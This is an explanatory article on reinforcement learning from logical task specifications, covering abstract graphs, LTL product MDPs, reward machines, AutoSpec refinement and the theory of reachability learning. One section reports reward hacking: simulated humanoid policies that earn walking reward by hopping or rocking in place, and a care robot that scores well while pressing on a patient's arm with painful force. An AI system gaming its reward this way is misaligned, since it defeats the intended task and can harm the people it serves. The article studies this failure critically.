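# Combining logical task specifications, planning and reinforcement learning

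## Tasks, policies and the two levels of control

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. This works well for short skills such as walking or grasping, but much less well for long tasks whose parts must happen in a certain order. One way to handle long tasks is to combine reinforcement learning with logic and planning. A person writes the task as a logical formula, an algorithm breaks the formula into short sub-tasks, and reinforcement learning trains a separate controller for each. A planner then determines which controller runs when.

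A small navigation task in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows most of what makes combining logical specifications, planning and reinforcement learning both useful and difficult. A simulated robot starts in the bottom-left room of a building with nine rooms, arranged in three rows of three. It has to reach either the top-left or the bottom-right room, and then the top-right room, without ever touching the obstacle in the middle room of the left-hand column. Thick walls separate the rooms, and doors connect some of them. There is no direct route from the bottom-right room to the top-right one, which can't be inferred from the wording of the task.

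### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state and depend only on the current state and action. In the nine-room building, the state is the robot's position (x, y) and an action is a speed v and a direction θ. Ignoring walls, the next position is (x + v cos θ, y + v sin θ), so the only randomness is in the starting point, which varies slightly between attempts.

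Moves are more random in the four-room grid that Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) used for their experiments in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. A move "up" takes the agent up with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. An agent that would hit a wall stays where it is.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a run (often called a trajectory) is the sequence of states and actions it produces. The simplest policies depend only on the current state, which is often not enough for a long task. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of a robot that must visit the top-left room and then return to its starting point. Halfway along, the robot's position is the same on both legs of the trip, so a policy without memory cannot determine whether it should go up or down. They therefore define a policy as a function of the whole run so far. In practice, a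 record of the completed sub-tasks is enough.

In standard reinforcement learning the agent also receives a reward, a number, after every action, and it tries to maximise the expected return

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. The four-room grid pays a reward of 1 at the goal and uses γ = 0.9. Twenty further steps of delay cut the value of that reward to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Silver and Ciosek (2012), in *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, offer another reading of the same number: at every step the run breaks off with probability 1 − γ, so 0.12 is the chance of surviving twenty steps. Discounting can therefore favour a quick, risky route over a slow, safe one.

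### From rewards to specifications

A specification replaces the running total with a logical formula that each run either satisfies or violates. In the nine-room task, a run satisfies the specification if it passes the obstacle without touching it, enters the top-left room and then goes on to the top-right room. A run that touches the obstacle violates it, as does a run that gets no further than the bottom-right room. A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a run it produces satisfies the specification. If 93 of 100 test runs satisfy it, the estimate is 0.93.

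The learning problem is then to find a policy π that maximises Pr(ζ ⊨ φ), where ζ is a run generated by π, φ is the specification, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The transition probabilities are unknown, but the learner has a simulator in which it can try actions and observe where they lead. Jothimurugan and colleagues also assume that the simulator can restart from any state the agent has visited before. This is a strong assumption, because a physical robot cannot be restarted this way. Where restarts are impossible, they suggest reaching the desired state by running the policies already learned.

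*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) has a driving example that illustrates the difference between the two kinds of objective. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten and arrives safely on the rest has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. Driving has the higher expected return as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Someone who chose these three numbers would probably not approve of a driver who crashes only slightly less often than that.

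Under the specification "arrive without crashing", the same driver has a satisfaction probability of 0.9, which is simply the chance of arriving without a crash. But the parked car and the car that always crashes both get 0, and most people would want to tell those apart. A yes-or-no formula can't express how much better or worse one outcome is than another, whereas a reward function can, but it requires the designer to assign a value to every outcome.

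### Why a single reward is hard to write and hard to learn from

The most faithful reward for a long task is also the simplest, giving 1 for a run that satisfies the specification and 0 for any other. Without discounting, its expected value equals the probability of satisfying the specification. But this reward is sparse, and as Muslimani and colleagues note, current algorithms struggle to learn from infrequent signals. As an invented example, suppose an untrained robot completes each stage of a task by luck once in 100 attempts. It will complete a two-stage task about once in 10,000 runs, and a five-stage task about once in ten billion. Runs that complete only some of the stages return the same 0 as runs that complete none, so the robot has almost nothing to learn from.

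Designers usually respond with dense rewards, which are given for signs of progress but can introduce errors. In the nine-room building, an obvious choice would be to reward straight-line closeness to the top-right room. The top-left and bottom-right rooms would then receive the same reward because they are equally far away, even though only the top-left room has a direct route there. A robot in the bottom-right room would get the most immediate reward by pressing against a wall.

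An agent can even collect a badly chosen reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods in which language models write and revise reward functions, examines the walking and crawling rewards in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two controllers by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much. The paper also describes a simulated care task in which a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

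Only two people rated naturalness, and both co-wrote the study, so their judgments carry limited weight. The hand-written controllers are better evidence, because whether rocking in place counts as walking is not a matter of taste.

There is also little method for avoiding such rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications whose authors described how they chose their reward functions. All eight adjusted weights or terms by hand until the learned driving looked satisfactory. The sample is small, but the lack of any exception suggests that the practice is common. Failures are also difficult to count. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which studies reward hacking by language models, describes the means of measuring it across models and tasks as still limited.

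A logical specification removes one source of these errors, because the designer no longer has to weigh many terms against each other. The designer still has to include every requirement, however. If a formula requires the robot to scratch the right spot but sets no limit on force, the run with 3 kilonewtons also satisfies it.

### Why splitting the task helps

By itself a specification makes learning no easier, since a single verdict at the end of a run is as sparse as feedback can be. The help comes from the structure of the formula. The nine-room task contains four smaller ones:

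- from the start to the top-left room
- from the start to the bottom-right room
- from the top-left room to the top-right room
- from the bottom-right room to the top-right room

Each is a reach-avoid sub-task, in which the agent must get from one region of states to another without entering forbidden states, here those that touch the obstacle. Jothimurugan and colleagues derive these sub-tasks automatically from a formula in SpectRL, a specification language for reinforcement learning, and arrange them as a graph.

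With the invented odds from above, a robot that practises each stage separately first succeeds after about 100 attempts per stage, compared with 10,000 for the undivided task. This holds only if practice for the second stage can begin in the room where the first stage ends, which is why we assume a simulator with restarts.

The general idea, called hierarchical reinforcement learning, is older than its use with logic. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists several benefits. Nearby subgoals make exploration easier. The agent can trace a failure to one segment of the run instead of searching all of it. Skills learned for one task can be reused in another, and a human can follow "reach the stairs, then descend" far more easily than a list of forces on joints.

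Plans also become shorter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a controller that acts every 0.03 seconds. A minute of behaviour then requires 2,000 actions, but only twelve choices if it is divided into five-second skills.

Single actions are always enough to express an optimal policy, so limiting an agent to a fixed set of skills can lower the best achievable result but never raise it. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot whose ready-made skill for opening doors may fail on a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle. They also warn that dividing a task in a way that suits the environment badly can slow learning, and that discovering a good division from experience sometimes takes more work than solving the whole task directly.

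With a specification, the agent doesn't have to discover how to split the task, because the person who writes the formula supplies the split. That split can still suit the environment badly. The fourth sub-task in the list above follows logically from the formula, but the walls make it a poor one to attempt. A formula can also be too coarse to guide learning. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) presents a method that searches for a more detailed formula, where any run that satisfies it also satisfies the original.

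### The planner and the sub-task policies

Control then happens on two levels. The planner picks a sub-task that can start from the agent's current state. The policy for that sub-task chooses every action until the agent reaches the sub-task's exit region or fails by entering a forbidden state or running out of time. If the agent succeeds, the planner picks the next sub-task from the agent's new state.

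*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) gives each lower-level sub-task policy, or "subsystem", a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. The exit set of one subsystem must either lie entirely inside the entry set of another or not overlap with it at all. Otherwise, the planner could choose a next subsystem that can start from only some of those exit states.

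Their example is a labyrinth with lava in some rooms. Each subsystem crosses one room, and the whole journey must succeed with a probability of at least 0.95. In the planner's model, a failed subsystem sends the run to a permanent failure state.

Planners differ in how much they decide during the run. Neary and colleagues' planner selects a subsystem each time the previous one finishes. Jothimurugan and colleagues' planner chooses a complete sequence in advance and then follows it in order. They acknowledge that the best continuation may depend on exactly where in a room the robot arrives, which a fixed sequence cannot take into account.

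Sutton and colleagues gave the standard definition of an action that lasts for many steps, which they called an option. An option has three parts: an initiation set (the states in which it may begin), a policy, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example, an option for opening a door may begin wherever there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends once the door is open. A sub-task policy fits this definition, with its entry region as the initiation set and termination in its exit region. Its time limit requires a slight extension of the definition, which they also provide, because the option must then keep track of how long it has been running.

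Sutton and colleagues showed that choosing among options is a known kind of decision process, in which actions take varying amounts of time, so existing planning methods apply. In the four-room grid, they supplied eight options, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of its two exits. The planning algorithm swept over the grid repeatedly, improving its estimate of every state's value. With single moves only, accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per sweep, so most cells still had their initial values after two sweeps. With the options, accurate values reached the whole grid in two sweeps.

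The options could reach the goal in that experiment because it was a doorway. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the options alone could not reach it, so the planner also needed single moves. The authors caution that adding options can even slow planning.

In the nine-room building, the obstacle stands on the way to the top-left room, so the bottom-right room is the easier first stop, but a planner that chooses it ends up behind a wall. Jothimurugan and colleagues compared their method with several others on variants of the task, averaging over ten runs. Most methods did reasonably well when the robot only had to reach one of the two corner rooms, or only the top-left one while avoiding the obstacle. When the robot also had to go on to the top-right room, only one of the other methods learned the task without the obstacle, and none learned it when the robot had to avoid the obstacle.

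The designers of the winning method ran these simulations themselves, but the pattern fits the layout of the building, where each stage is learnable and the hard part is choosing the right first one. The formula alone is not enough to make that choice, because the planner also needs to know how often each sub-task policy succeeds, which can't be measured until the policies have been trained.

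## From a formula to a graph of sub-tasks

An algorithm can identify a formula's sub-tasks before training begins. The difficulty depends on the language the formula is written in. SpectRL, the language used for the nine-room task, has only four constructions, and each corresponds to a simple operation on graphs.

### The SpectRL language

The smallest parts of a SpectRL formula are predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on a single state. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example "reach s", which is true in every state s′ within distance 1 of s (‖s′ − s‖ < 1). Designers can join predicates with "and" and "or". The grammar has no "not", so avoiding an obstacle requires a separate predicate that is true wherever the robot is clear of it.

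If b stands for any predicate, the grammar of specifications is

φ ::= achieve b | φ₁ ensuring b | φ₁; φ₂ | φ₁ or φ₂

The vertical bars separate the alternatives. For finite runs, they have the following meanings:

- A run satisfies "achieve b" if it reaches a state where b is true.
- A run satisfies "φ₁ ensuring b" if it satisfies φ₁ and b is true in all of its states.
- A run satisfies "φ₁; φ₂" if it consists of a first part that satisfies φ₁ and a second part that satisfies φ₂.
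- A run satisfies "φ₁ or φ₂" if it satisfies at least one of the two.

An infinite run satisfies a formula if some finite beginning of it does, so nothing that happens later can undo a success.

Let TL, BR and TR be true in the top-left, bottom-right and top-right rooms, and let "clear" be true wherever the robot isn't touching the obstacle. The nine-room task is then

((achieve TL or achieve BR); achieve TR) ensuring clear

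The position of "ensuring" matters. One of the variants that Jothimurugan and colleagues tested applies it only to the first visit to the top-left room:

((achieve TL ensuring clear) or achieve BR); achieve TR

Under this formula, a robot may touch the obstacle on its way to the bottom-right room or after visiting the top-left one. This matters little in the nine-room building, because the obstacle is not on the direct route from the top-left room to the top-right one, but it could matter in another building.

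The same four constructions can also express manipulation tasks. For a simulated robot arm that picks up a block, the formula is a sequence of four "achieve" clauses: the gripper is near the block, the gripper holds the block, the block is off the table, and the block is at its destination.

### Building the abstract graph

In an abstract graph, each vertex stands for a region of states and each edge for a sub-task. Every edge also has a set of safe runs, which are the runs that the agent may use to get from one region to the next. One vertex is the initial vertex, and one or more are final. The algorithm starts with the innermost parts of the formula and works outwards. For the nine-room task it proceeds as follows:

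1. **achieve.** Each of the three "achieve" clauses becomes a graph with two vertices and one edge. The first vertex stands for all states, and the second for the region where the predicate is true. Every run is safe.
2. **or.** The algorithm merges the initial vertices of the graphs for TL and BR. The result has one initial vertex with an edge to TL and another to BR, both of which are final.
3. **Sequence.** The algorithm removes the initial vertex of the graph for TR and draws edges to TR from both final vertices of the graph built in step 2. TR is now the only final vertex.
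4. **ensuring.** The shape of the graph stays the same. The algorithm removes from each edge every run that touches the obstacle, and removes from each target region every state that does.

The finished graph has four vertices and four edges, which are the four reach-avoid sub-tasks of the nine-room task.

Sequences need care when their two halves have different constraints. Suppose a robot must reach one room while staying quiet and then a second room while staying slow. The formula requires the robot to have reached the first room by the time the first half ends, but it doesn't specify when that is. A run along the edge between the two rooms is therefore safe if the robot stays quiet for some initial stretch and slow for the rest. Jothimurugan and colleagues show that no edge needs more than two constraints in a row.

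A run satisfies the graph if it follows some path from the initial vertex to a final one. More exactly, there must be a path u₀ → u₁ → … → uₖ and times 0 = i₀ ≤ i₁ < … < iₖ such that the state at each time iⱼ lies in the region of uⱼ, and each stretch between two successive times is safe for its edge. The central theorem is that for every infinite run ζ,

ζ ⊨ φ if and only if ζ ⊨ G

where G is the abstract graph built from φ. The proof checks that each of the four rules preserves this equivalence. A policy therefore has the same satisfaction probability for the graph as for the formula, and nothing is lost in translation.

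The graph also stays small, with at most |φ| + 1 vertices, where |φ| is the number of operators in the formula. The nine-room formula has six operators (three "achieve", one "or", one semicolon and one "ensuring"), so its graph can have at most seven vertices. It actually has four, because only "achieve" adds a vertex.

The number of edges can grow faster than the number of vertices. A task with ten successive choices, each among three rooms, gives a graph with 31 vertices but 84 edges, and each edge may need its own policy. The graph has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths, so a planner needs a search algorithm instead of trying every path.

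### Linear temporal logic and the product MDP

SpectRL is a fragment of linear temporal logic (LTL), a widely used language for describing how a system should behave over time. An LTL formula starts from propositions, which play the same role as predicates, and combines them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and four temporal operators:

- X a ("next") means that a is true at the next step.
- F a ("eventually") means that a is true now or at some later step.
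- G a ("always") means that a is true now and at every later step.
- a U b ("until") means that b is true now or at some later step, and a is true at every step before that.

SpectRL's "achieve" corresponds to F and its "ensuring" to G. In LTL, the nine-room task is

¬obstacle U ((TL ∨ BR) ∧ (¬obstacle U TR))

LTL can also express tasks that SpectRL can't. For example, G F a means that at every moment, a is true then or at some later time, so a must be true infinitely often.

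An LTL formula is usually translated into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that changes state at each step according to which propositions are true. An automaton for the nine-room task needs four states: no corner visited yet, corner visited, finished, and failed. A labelling function L provides the automaton's input by mapping each environment state to the set of propositions that are true there.

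The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is a state of the environment and q a state of the automaton. If δ is the automaton's transition rule, the probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under action a is

P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

This solves the memory problem for the robot that must visit the top-left room and then return. Because q differs between the outward and return trips, a policy that depends only on the current pair (s, q) can choose the right direction.

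*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, 2023) explains that most methods then attach rewards to the transitions of the product MDP, so that the expected total reward roughly matches the probability that the automaton accepts the run, and apply a standard learning algorithm. The rewards are usually sparse. In continuous environments, most of these methods also train a single neural network for the whole task, so they don't benefit from its division into parts.

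The abstract graph also differs from the automaton by giving each room its own vertex. In the automaton, visiting either corner room leads to the same state, since the rest of the task is the same. With separate vertices, a planner can compare the two routes to the top-right room and learn that one of them is blocked.

### Tasks that never end

Suppose a robot has to patrol two rooms forever, which in LTL is G F A ∧ G F B. No finite beginning of a run satisfies this formula. An abstract graph has no cycles, so each of its paths ends after finitely many sub-tasks, and it can't represent the patrol. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* suggests splitting such tasks into a finite first part and a repeating cycle, but leaves this for future work.

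Büchi automata handle endless runs by accepting a run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Some of these automata have to guess. The one for the formula F G a, which means that a is always true from some point on, must guess when that point has come. Guessing is a problem in an MDP because later events are random. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata make all their guesses before they enter the part that contains the accepting states, and in the product MDP the agent can make each guess as an extra action.

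An endless task then reduces to reaching a set of states. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, describe the reduction, which goes back to work from 1995, in two steps:

1. Find the set W of all states from which some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1.
2. Find a policy that maximises the probability of reaching W.

The maximum probability of satisfying the task equals the maximum probability of reaching W. Once inside W, the agent switches to a policy that satisfies the task with probability 1.

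Suppose the door between rooms A and B opens on half of the robot's attempts. The robot can keep trying, so each time it needs to go through, it eventually succeeds with probability 1, and every state in the two rooms belongs to W. If the robot first has to cross a bridge from which it falls one time in ten, the highest satisfaction probability is 0.9, and the robot can fail only before it reaches W.

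Now suppose there is no bridge, but the robot has a 1% chance of a fatal fall each time it moves between the rooms. It survives 500 crossings with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, and this probability approaches 0 as the number of crossings grows. W is then empty, and every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0. A robot that patrols for years before it falls scores no better than one that never moves, so a yes-or-no specification can be a poor way to compare policies for endless tasks.

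The first step depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities, so efficient graph algorithms can find W when the model is known. A learner that has only samples can mistake a very rare transition for an impossible one.

### Reward machines

Reward machines put an automaton to a different use. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, define one as a finite set of machine states, an initial state, a set of terminal states, a set of propositions and two functions. At step t, the labelling function gives the set ωₜ of true propositions, and the machine computes

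uₜ = δᵤ(uₜ₋₁, ωₜ) and rₜ = δᵣ(uₜ₋₁, ωₜ)

where uₜ is its new state and rₜ the reward for that step. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid must reach a red triangle, then a green object, and then a blue object that isn't a triangle. The machine has a state for each stage and pays a reward of 1 at the end.

The agent learns a policy that depends on both the environment's state and the machine's state, as in a product MDP. Because there is no planner, the agent has to discover by trial and error which branch of the machine leads to more reward. Jothimurugan and colleagues suspect that this is why the reward-machine methods in their comparison could not handle complex specifications.

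Reward machines are more flexible in other ways. They can contain loops, so Li and colleagues can reward an agent for visiting a red, a green and a blue triangle in turn as many times as possible. The machines can also give different rewards for different outcomes.

Reward machines, however, can remember only what a finite number of states can record. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the example of an agent that moves north by some distance y and must then move south by the same distance. An ordinary reward machine cannot store an arbitrary y. The paper's version can store values in variables, but it may then have infinitely many states. An abstract graph is also finite, so it has the same difficulty unless the designer adds y to the state of the environment.

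### Misread predicates and coarse formulas

All of these translations assume that the predicates are correct. Li and colleagues point out that a formal language specifies unambiguously how propositions combine, but the propositions can still be ambiguous. If "reach" is true within distance 1 of a room's centre and a wall runs through that circle, a robot on the wrong side of the wall satisfies the formula without entering the room. The theorem about abstract graphs still holds, but it applies to the task as written, which is not the intended one.

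Most methods rely on hand-written predicates, which are hard to produce when the agent sees only camera images. Li and colleagues instead trained a classifier to recognise each proposition from labelled example runs, and combined the results through a reward machine. They tested this on a simulated robot with two drawers and three boxes. For comparison, they trained another network to predict the reward for each whole task directly. The policy trained on those predictions had a high predicted return but earned almost no reward under the true labels.

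The classifiers did much better, even on a task that required picking up all three boxes, although no example run had involved more than one. However, the average score was only 0.61 out of 1 on a task that involved finding and lifting the green box. These results depend on accurately labelled example runs, and in this experiment a hand-written function provided the labels.

A formula can also be too coarse to learn from even when its predicates are correct. For example, an intermediate region may contain a trap that the robot can never leave. The trap is easy to overlook because the robot can reach the goal from most of the region, but a policy that enters the region at the wrong place will fail.

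AutoSpec, the method in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, looks for such problems after training. It takes an edge whose policy succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, collects runs of that policy, and tries four repairs in order:

- **SeqRefine** shrinks the target region to the part that runs have actually reached, and adds places where runs failed to the forbidden states.
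- **AddRefine** takes the midpoints of successful runs and turns the area around them into a new vertex, which splits the sub-task in two.
- **PastRefine** finds a boundary between starting states that led to success and those that led to failure, and keeps only the successful side.
- **OrRefine** adds a detour to the target through another vertex that already has an edge to it.

SeqRefine uses convex hulls, where the convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. If b is the target region and c the set of allowed states, the new versions are

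b′ = b ∩ hull(states in b that runs reached)

c′ = c \ hull(last k states of each run that entered a forbidden state)

where ∩ keeps only the states that are in both sets, \ removes the second set from the first, and the designer chooses k.

The paper proves that all four repairs are sound, meaning that any run that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the original, so an agent can't succeed by doing an easier task. Soundness doesn't guarantee that a repair is useful, because a formula that no run can satisfy is also a sound refinement of any other formula. AutoSpec has to train a new policy to test whether a repair helps. The paper also argues that no method can be both sound and certain to find a useful refinement whenever one exists, since even checking whether a policy reaches a region with a given probability is undecidable in general continuous environments.

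The experiments isolated each repair in a nine-room building designed to have the matching flaw:

| Flaw | Repair | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | SeqRefine (smaller target) | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest path uses a dangerous narrow passage | SeqRefine (more forbidden states) | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy | AddRefine | 20% | 90% |
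| Some starting states cannot reach the goal | PastRefine | 40% | 80% |

For OrRefine, the direct path was blocked and had a success rate of 0%, and the detour made the task possible.

These gains are large, but the flaws were made to suit the repairs. The figures also seem to conflict with the published algorithm, in which AutoSpec keeps a repair only if the new policy exceeds a threshold, set at 99% in all experiments. None of the policies in the table exceeds it, so the experiments apparently kept repairs that helped without reaching the threshold.

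A harder test used 100 rooms and a formula with two choices in sequence. AutoSpec raised the success rate from almost 0% to about 60% when it worked with DiRL, the learning method of Jothimurugan and colleagues. AutoSpec failed with LSTS, a method that spreads its training over all edges at once, because several edges never had a successful run. It needs data from such runs to make a repair, so it can only improve a policy that already works some of the time.

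The most convincing test placed the walls and regions of the 100 rooms at random, so nobody could choose flaws that suited the repairs. DiRL alone succeeded about 20% of the time. With AutoSpec, the success rate was about 60% according to the paper's main text and about 50% according to its appendix; either would be a clear improvement. The average running time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. However, the test used only five random layouts, and in four of them the main obstacle was the same exit from a central region.

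AutoSpec also helped a simulated robot arm get around an invisible wall. The paper presents this as evidence that the repairs work in high-dimensional spaces, but the state consisted only of the positions of the gripper and the goal. Convex hulls and flat boundaries may work much worse on camera images or on a robot with dozens of joints.

### Specifications drafted by language models

Language models can now write first drafts of these specifications. Li and colleagues report that ChatGPT-4o and o3 could turn plain-language descriptions of reward functions into reward machines without worked examples. A draft may look right but still contain a mistake, so some researchers combine the language model with an automatic checker.

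Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees*, had ChatGPT-5 divide a task into sub-tasks and write two formulas for each: one for when the sub-task is complete, and one for when the agent is close enough to the relevant object. Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together, then tested the formulas on a hand-built model of the environment. It checked three main properties:

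- Every run that finishes the whole task also completes the sub-task at some point.
- The agent is always near the object just before it completes the sub-task.
- The whole task can be finished without any completed sub-task becoming incomplete again.

It also checked that some runs never make a formula true, which rules out formulas that are true everywhere. When a check failed, the language model received a description of the failure, with a counterexample if one was available, and revised the formula.

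In one task, an agent had to open a door to a room with a key in it. Under the language model's first formula, this sub-task was complete whenever the state of the door was "open". But when the agent stood in the doorway, it hid the door, whose state changed to −1, and the sub-task became incomplete again. Z3 detected the problem, and the language model added −1 to the formula. In a robot-arm task, Z3 found a run in which the block reached its target before the gripper counted as near it, so the language model increased the allowed distance.

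The second repair loosened the formula until it passed, which was harmless here because the distance only guided the training. But it shows that Z3 tests whether formulas are consistent with each other and with the model, not whether they match what a person wants. The formula for finishing the whole task was part of the input, so if it had left out a requirement, such as a limit on force, none of the checks would have detected the omission. For the robot-arm tasks, the model only approximated the simulator, so a formula that passed every check could still fail in training.

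## Training a policy for one sub-task

The simplest way to train the policy for one edge of the abstract graph is with a sparse reward of 1 for reaching the exit region and 0 otherwise. But standard algorithms discount this reward, and discounting alone can make the agent learn the wrong policy.

### How discounting changes the task

If the agent's kth action takes it into the exit region, its return is γᵏ⁻¹. Suppose it can choose between a safe route that always reaches the exit but takes 100 steps, and a jump that reaches it immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a pit. The jump has an expected return of 0.5. The safe route has an expected return of γ⁹⁹, which is about 0.37 when γ = 0.99, a common setting, so the agent learns to jump. It learns the safe route only if γ is above 0.5^(1/99), or about 0.993.

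A higher discount factor only moves the problem to longer routes. With γ = 0.999, the optimal policy takes the 100-step route, but it would still choose the same jump over a safe route of 700 steps. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Alur and colleagues that no translation of "reach this region" into discounted rewards preserves optimal, or even nearly optimal, policies in every environment.

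Splitting a task reduces the distortion within each sub-task. A safe ten-step route has a return of about 0.91 when γ = 0.99. Since a policy's return can't exceed its probability of success, the policy with the highest return must succeed at least 91% of the time. But over ten such sub-tasks in a row, this guarantee drops to about 40%, hardly better than the 37% for a single 100-step task.

Setting γ to 1 causes a different problem, because the Bellman equations can then have more than one solution. If two states outside the exit region lead only to each other, the agent can never succeed from either, so both should have a value of 0. But without discounting, the equations require only that the two values be equal, so a value of 1 for both is also a solution. With any γ below 1, the only solution is 0.

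### Why no number of samples is enough

With a PAC guarantee, the learned policy is within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of samples known in advance. Such guarantees exist for discounted rewards. Palasamudram and colleagues report that two groups (Yang, Littman and Carbin, and Alur and colleagues) proved in 2022 that no such guarantee is possible for eventually reaching a region if the learner knows nothing about the transition probabilities.

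An invented example shows why. A robot stands at a jammed door, and each push opens it with probability p. The robot can also take a bridge to the other side, but it falls off half the time, which ends the run. A robot that keeps pushing eventually gets through with probability 1 if p is above 0, however small, but never gets through if p is 0. The best policy is therefore to keep pushing if p is above 0 and to take the bridge if p is 0. The wrong choice lowers the satisfaction probability by at least 0.5.

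Suppose the robot has pushed 10,000 times without success. This happens 99% of the time if p is one in a million and always if p is 0, so the learner can barely tell the two cases apart, although they call for different policies. More pushes don't remove this problem, because for any number of pushes there is a positive p small enough to make the same result almost certain.

Learning to stay out of danger forever is just as hard. An agent that keeps taking an action with crash probability p per step is certain to crash eventually unless p is 0, in which case it never crashes. Jothimurugan uses a family of MDPs to show that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications, which require the agent never to enter certain states.

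### Time limits, known probabilities and averages

The simplest solution is a time limit. If the robot has only 100 steps and p is one in a million, pushing succeeds with a probability of about 0.0001, so a learner that wrongly concludes that the door is stuck loses almost nothing. A time limit also makes discounting unnecessary, since every run ends.

The subsystems of Neary and colleagues have time limits of this kind. The drawback of a time limit is that the best action can depend on how much time is left. For example, with two steps remaining, an agent should try the jump, because it can no longer complete the 100-step route.

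Another way out is to know p_min, the smallest transition probability above 0. If an action could lead somewhere new, it would do so with probability at least p_min, so the chance of missing this in n tries is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To push that chance below δ, the learner needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

tries. With p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that means 299 tries of each action in each state. With p_min at one in a million, it means about three million. Someone who built a simulator with explicit dice rolls may know p_min, but nobody can read it off a physical robot.

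Le and colleagues (2024), whose method Palasamudram and colleagues describe, avoid both assumptions by using limit-average rewards. For a reach task, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step after it reaches the goal, and a run's score is its average reward over infinitely many steps. A run that reaches the goal scores 1, and any other run scores 0. The time taken to reach the goal doesn't affect the score, because a finite number of steps without reward does not change the average.

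To find a policy that is optimal for this average, the method solves a sequence of discounted problems with γ closer and closer to 1. In a finite MDP, once γ is above some threshold, a policy that is optimal for the discounted problem is also optimal for the average. In the example with the jump, the threshold is 0.993. The learner can't calculate the threshold without knowing the MDP, so Le and colleagues can prove that the policies approach the optimum but not how long they take to get close. They also did not implement the method.

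### Learning in stages

Palasamudram and colleagues turn the approach based on p_min into an algorithm that guesses the number instead of knowing it. In stage k, the algorithm sets three quantities to 1/2ᵏ: its guess pₖ for the smallest transition probability, the error εₖ that it allows in the policy's satisfaction probability, and the chance δₖ that the stage fails. Each stage then goes as follows:

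1. **Simulate.** The agent carries out Nₖ runs. At each step it picks a random action with a fixed probability μ, and otherwise one of the best actions from the previous stage. A run ends when the agent reaches the goal or seems to be stuck in a loop.
2. **Estimate.** The algorithm counts how often each action led to each next state, and subtracts a safety allowance c = √(ln(2/δ_P) / 2n) from the observed frequency, where n is the number of tries and δ_P the accepted chance of error. If an action worked in 700 of 1,000 tries and δ_P = 0.05, the algorithm uses 0.657 instead of 0.7.
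3. **Merge loops.** It replaces every group of states among which the agent can circulate forever with a single state.
4. **Bound the values.** It calculates a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal from each state. Because of the safety allowance, the estimated probabilities for an action add up to less than 1. The missing part counts as failure in the lower bound and as success in the upper bound.
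5. **Choose a policy.** In each state, it picks an action with the highest upper bound. In merged groups, the policy heads for the best way out.

Merging the loops solves the problem of the two states that lead only to each other. In the paper's example, the true probability of success from the start is 0.5. Merging lets both bounds reach 0.5, whereas the upper bound would otherwise get stuck at 1. The algorithm uses the earlier formula for n, with pₖ in place of p_min, to decide whether the agent is really in a loop.

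Early guesses pₖ may be too high, and the algorithm can then mistake a stiff door for a locked one. But pₖ halves at every stage, and once it is no larger than p_min, each stage produces a policy within εₖ of the best with probability at least 1 − δₖ. The algorithm considers only policies that choose one fixed action per state. A finite MDP has finitely many of these, so there is a gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once εₖ is below this gap, any policy within εₖ of the best is optimal.

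The failure chances 1/2ᵏ add up to a finite total, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and every policy from some stage on is exactly optimal. Le and colleagues' guarantee is weaker, because it allows policies that keep getting better without ever being optimal.

This is consistent with the impossibility result, because the learner never finds out that it has reached the decisive stage. If the door opens once in a million pushes, the guess becomes small enough at stage 20, but a learner at stage 15 cannot know that it should continue.

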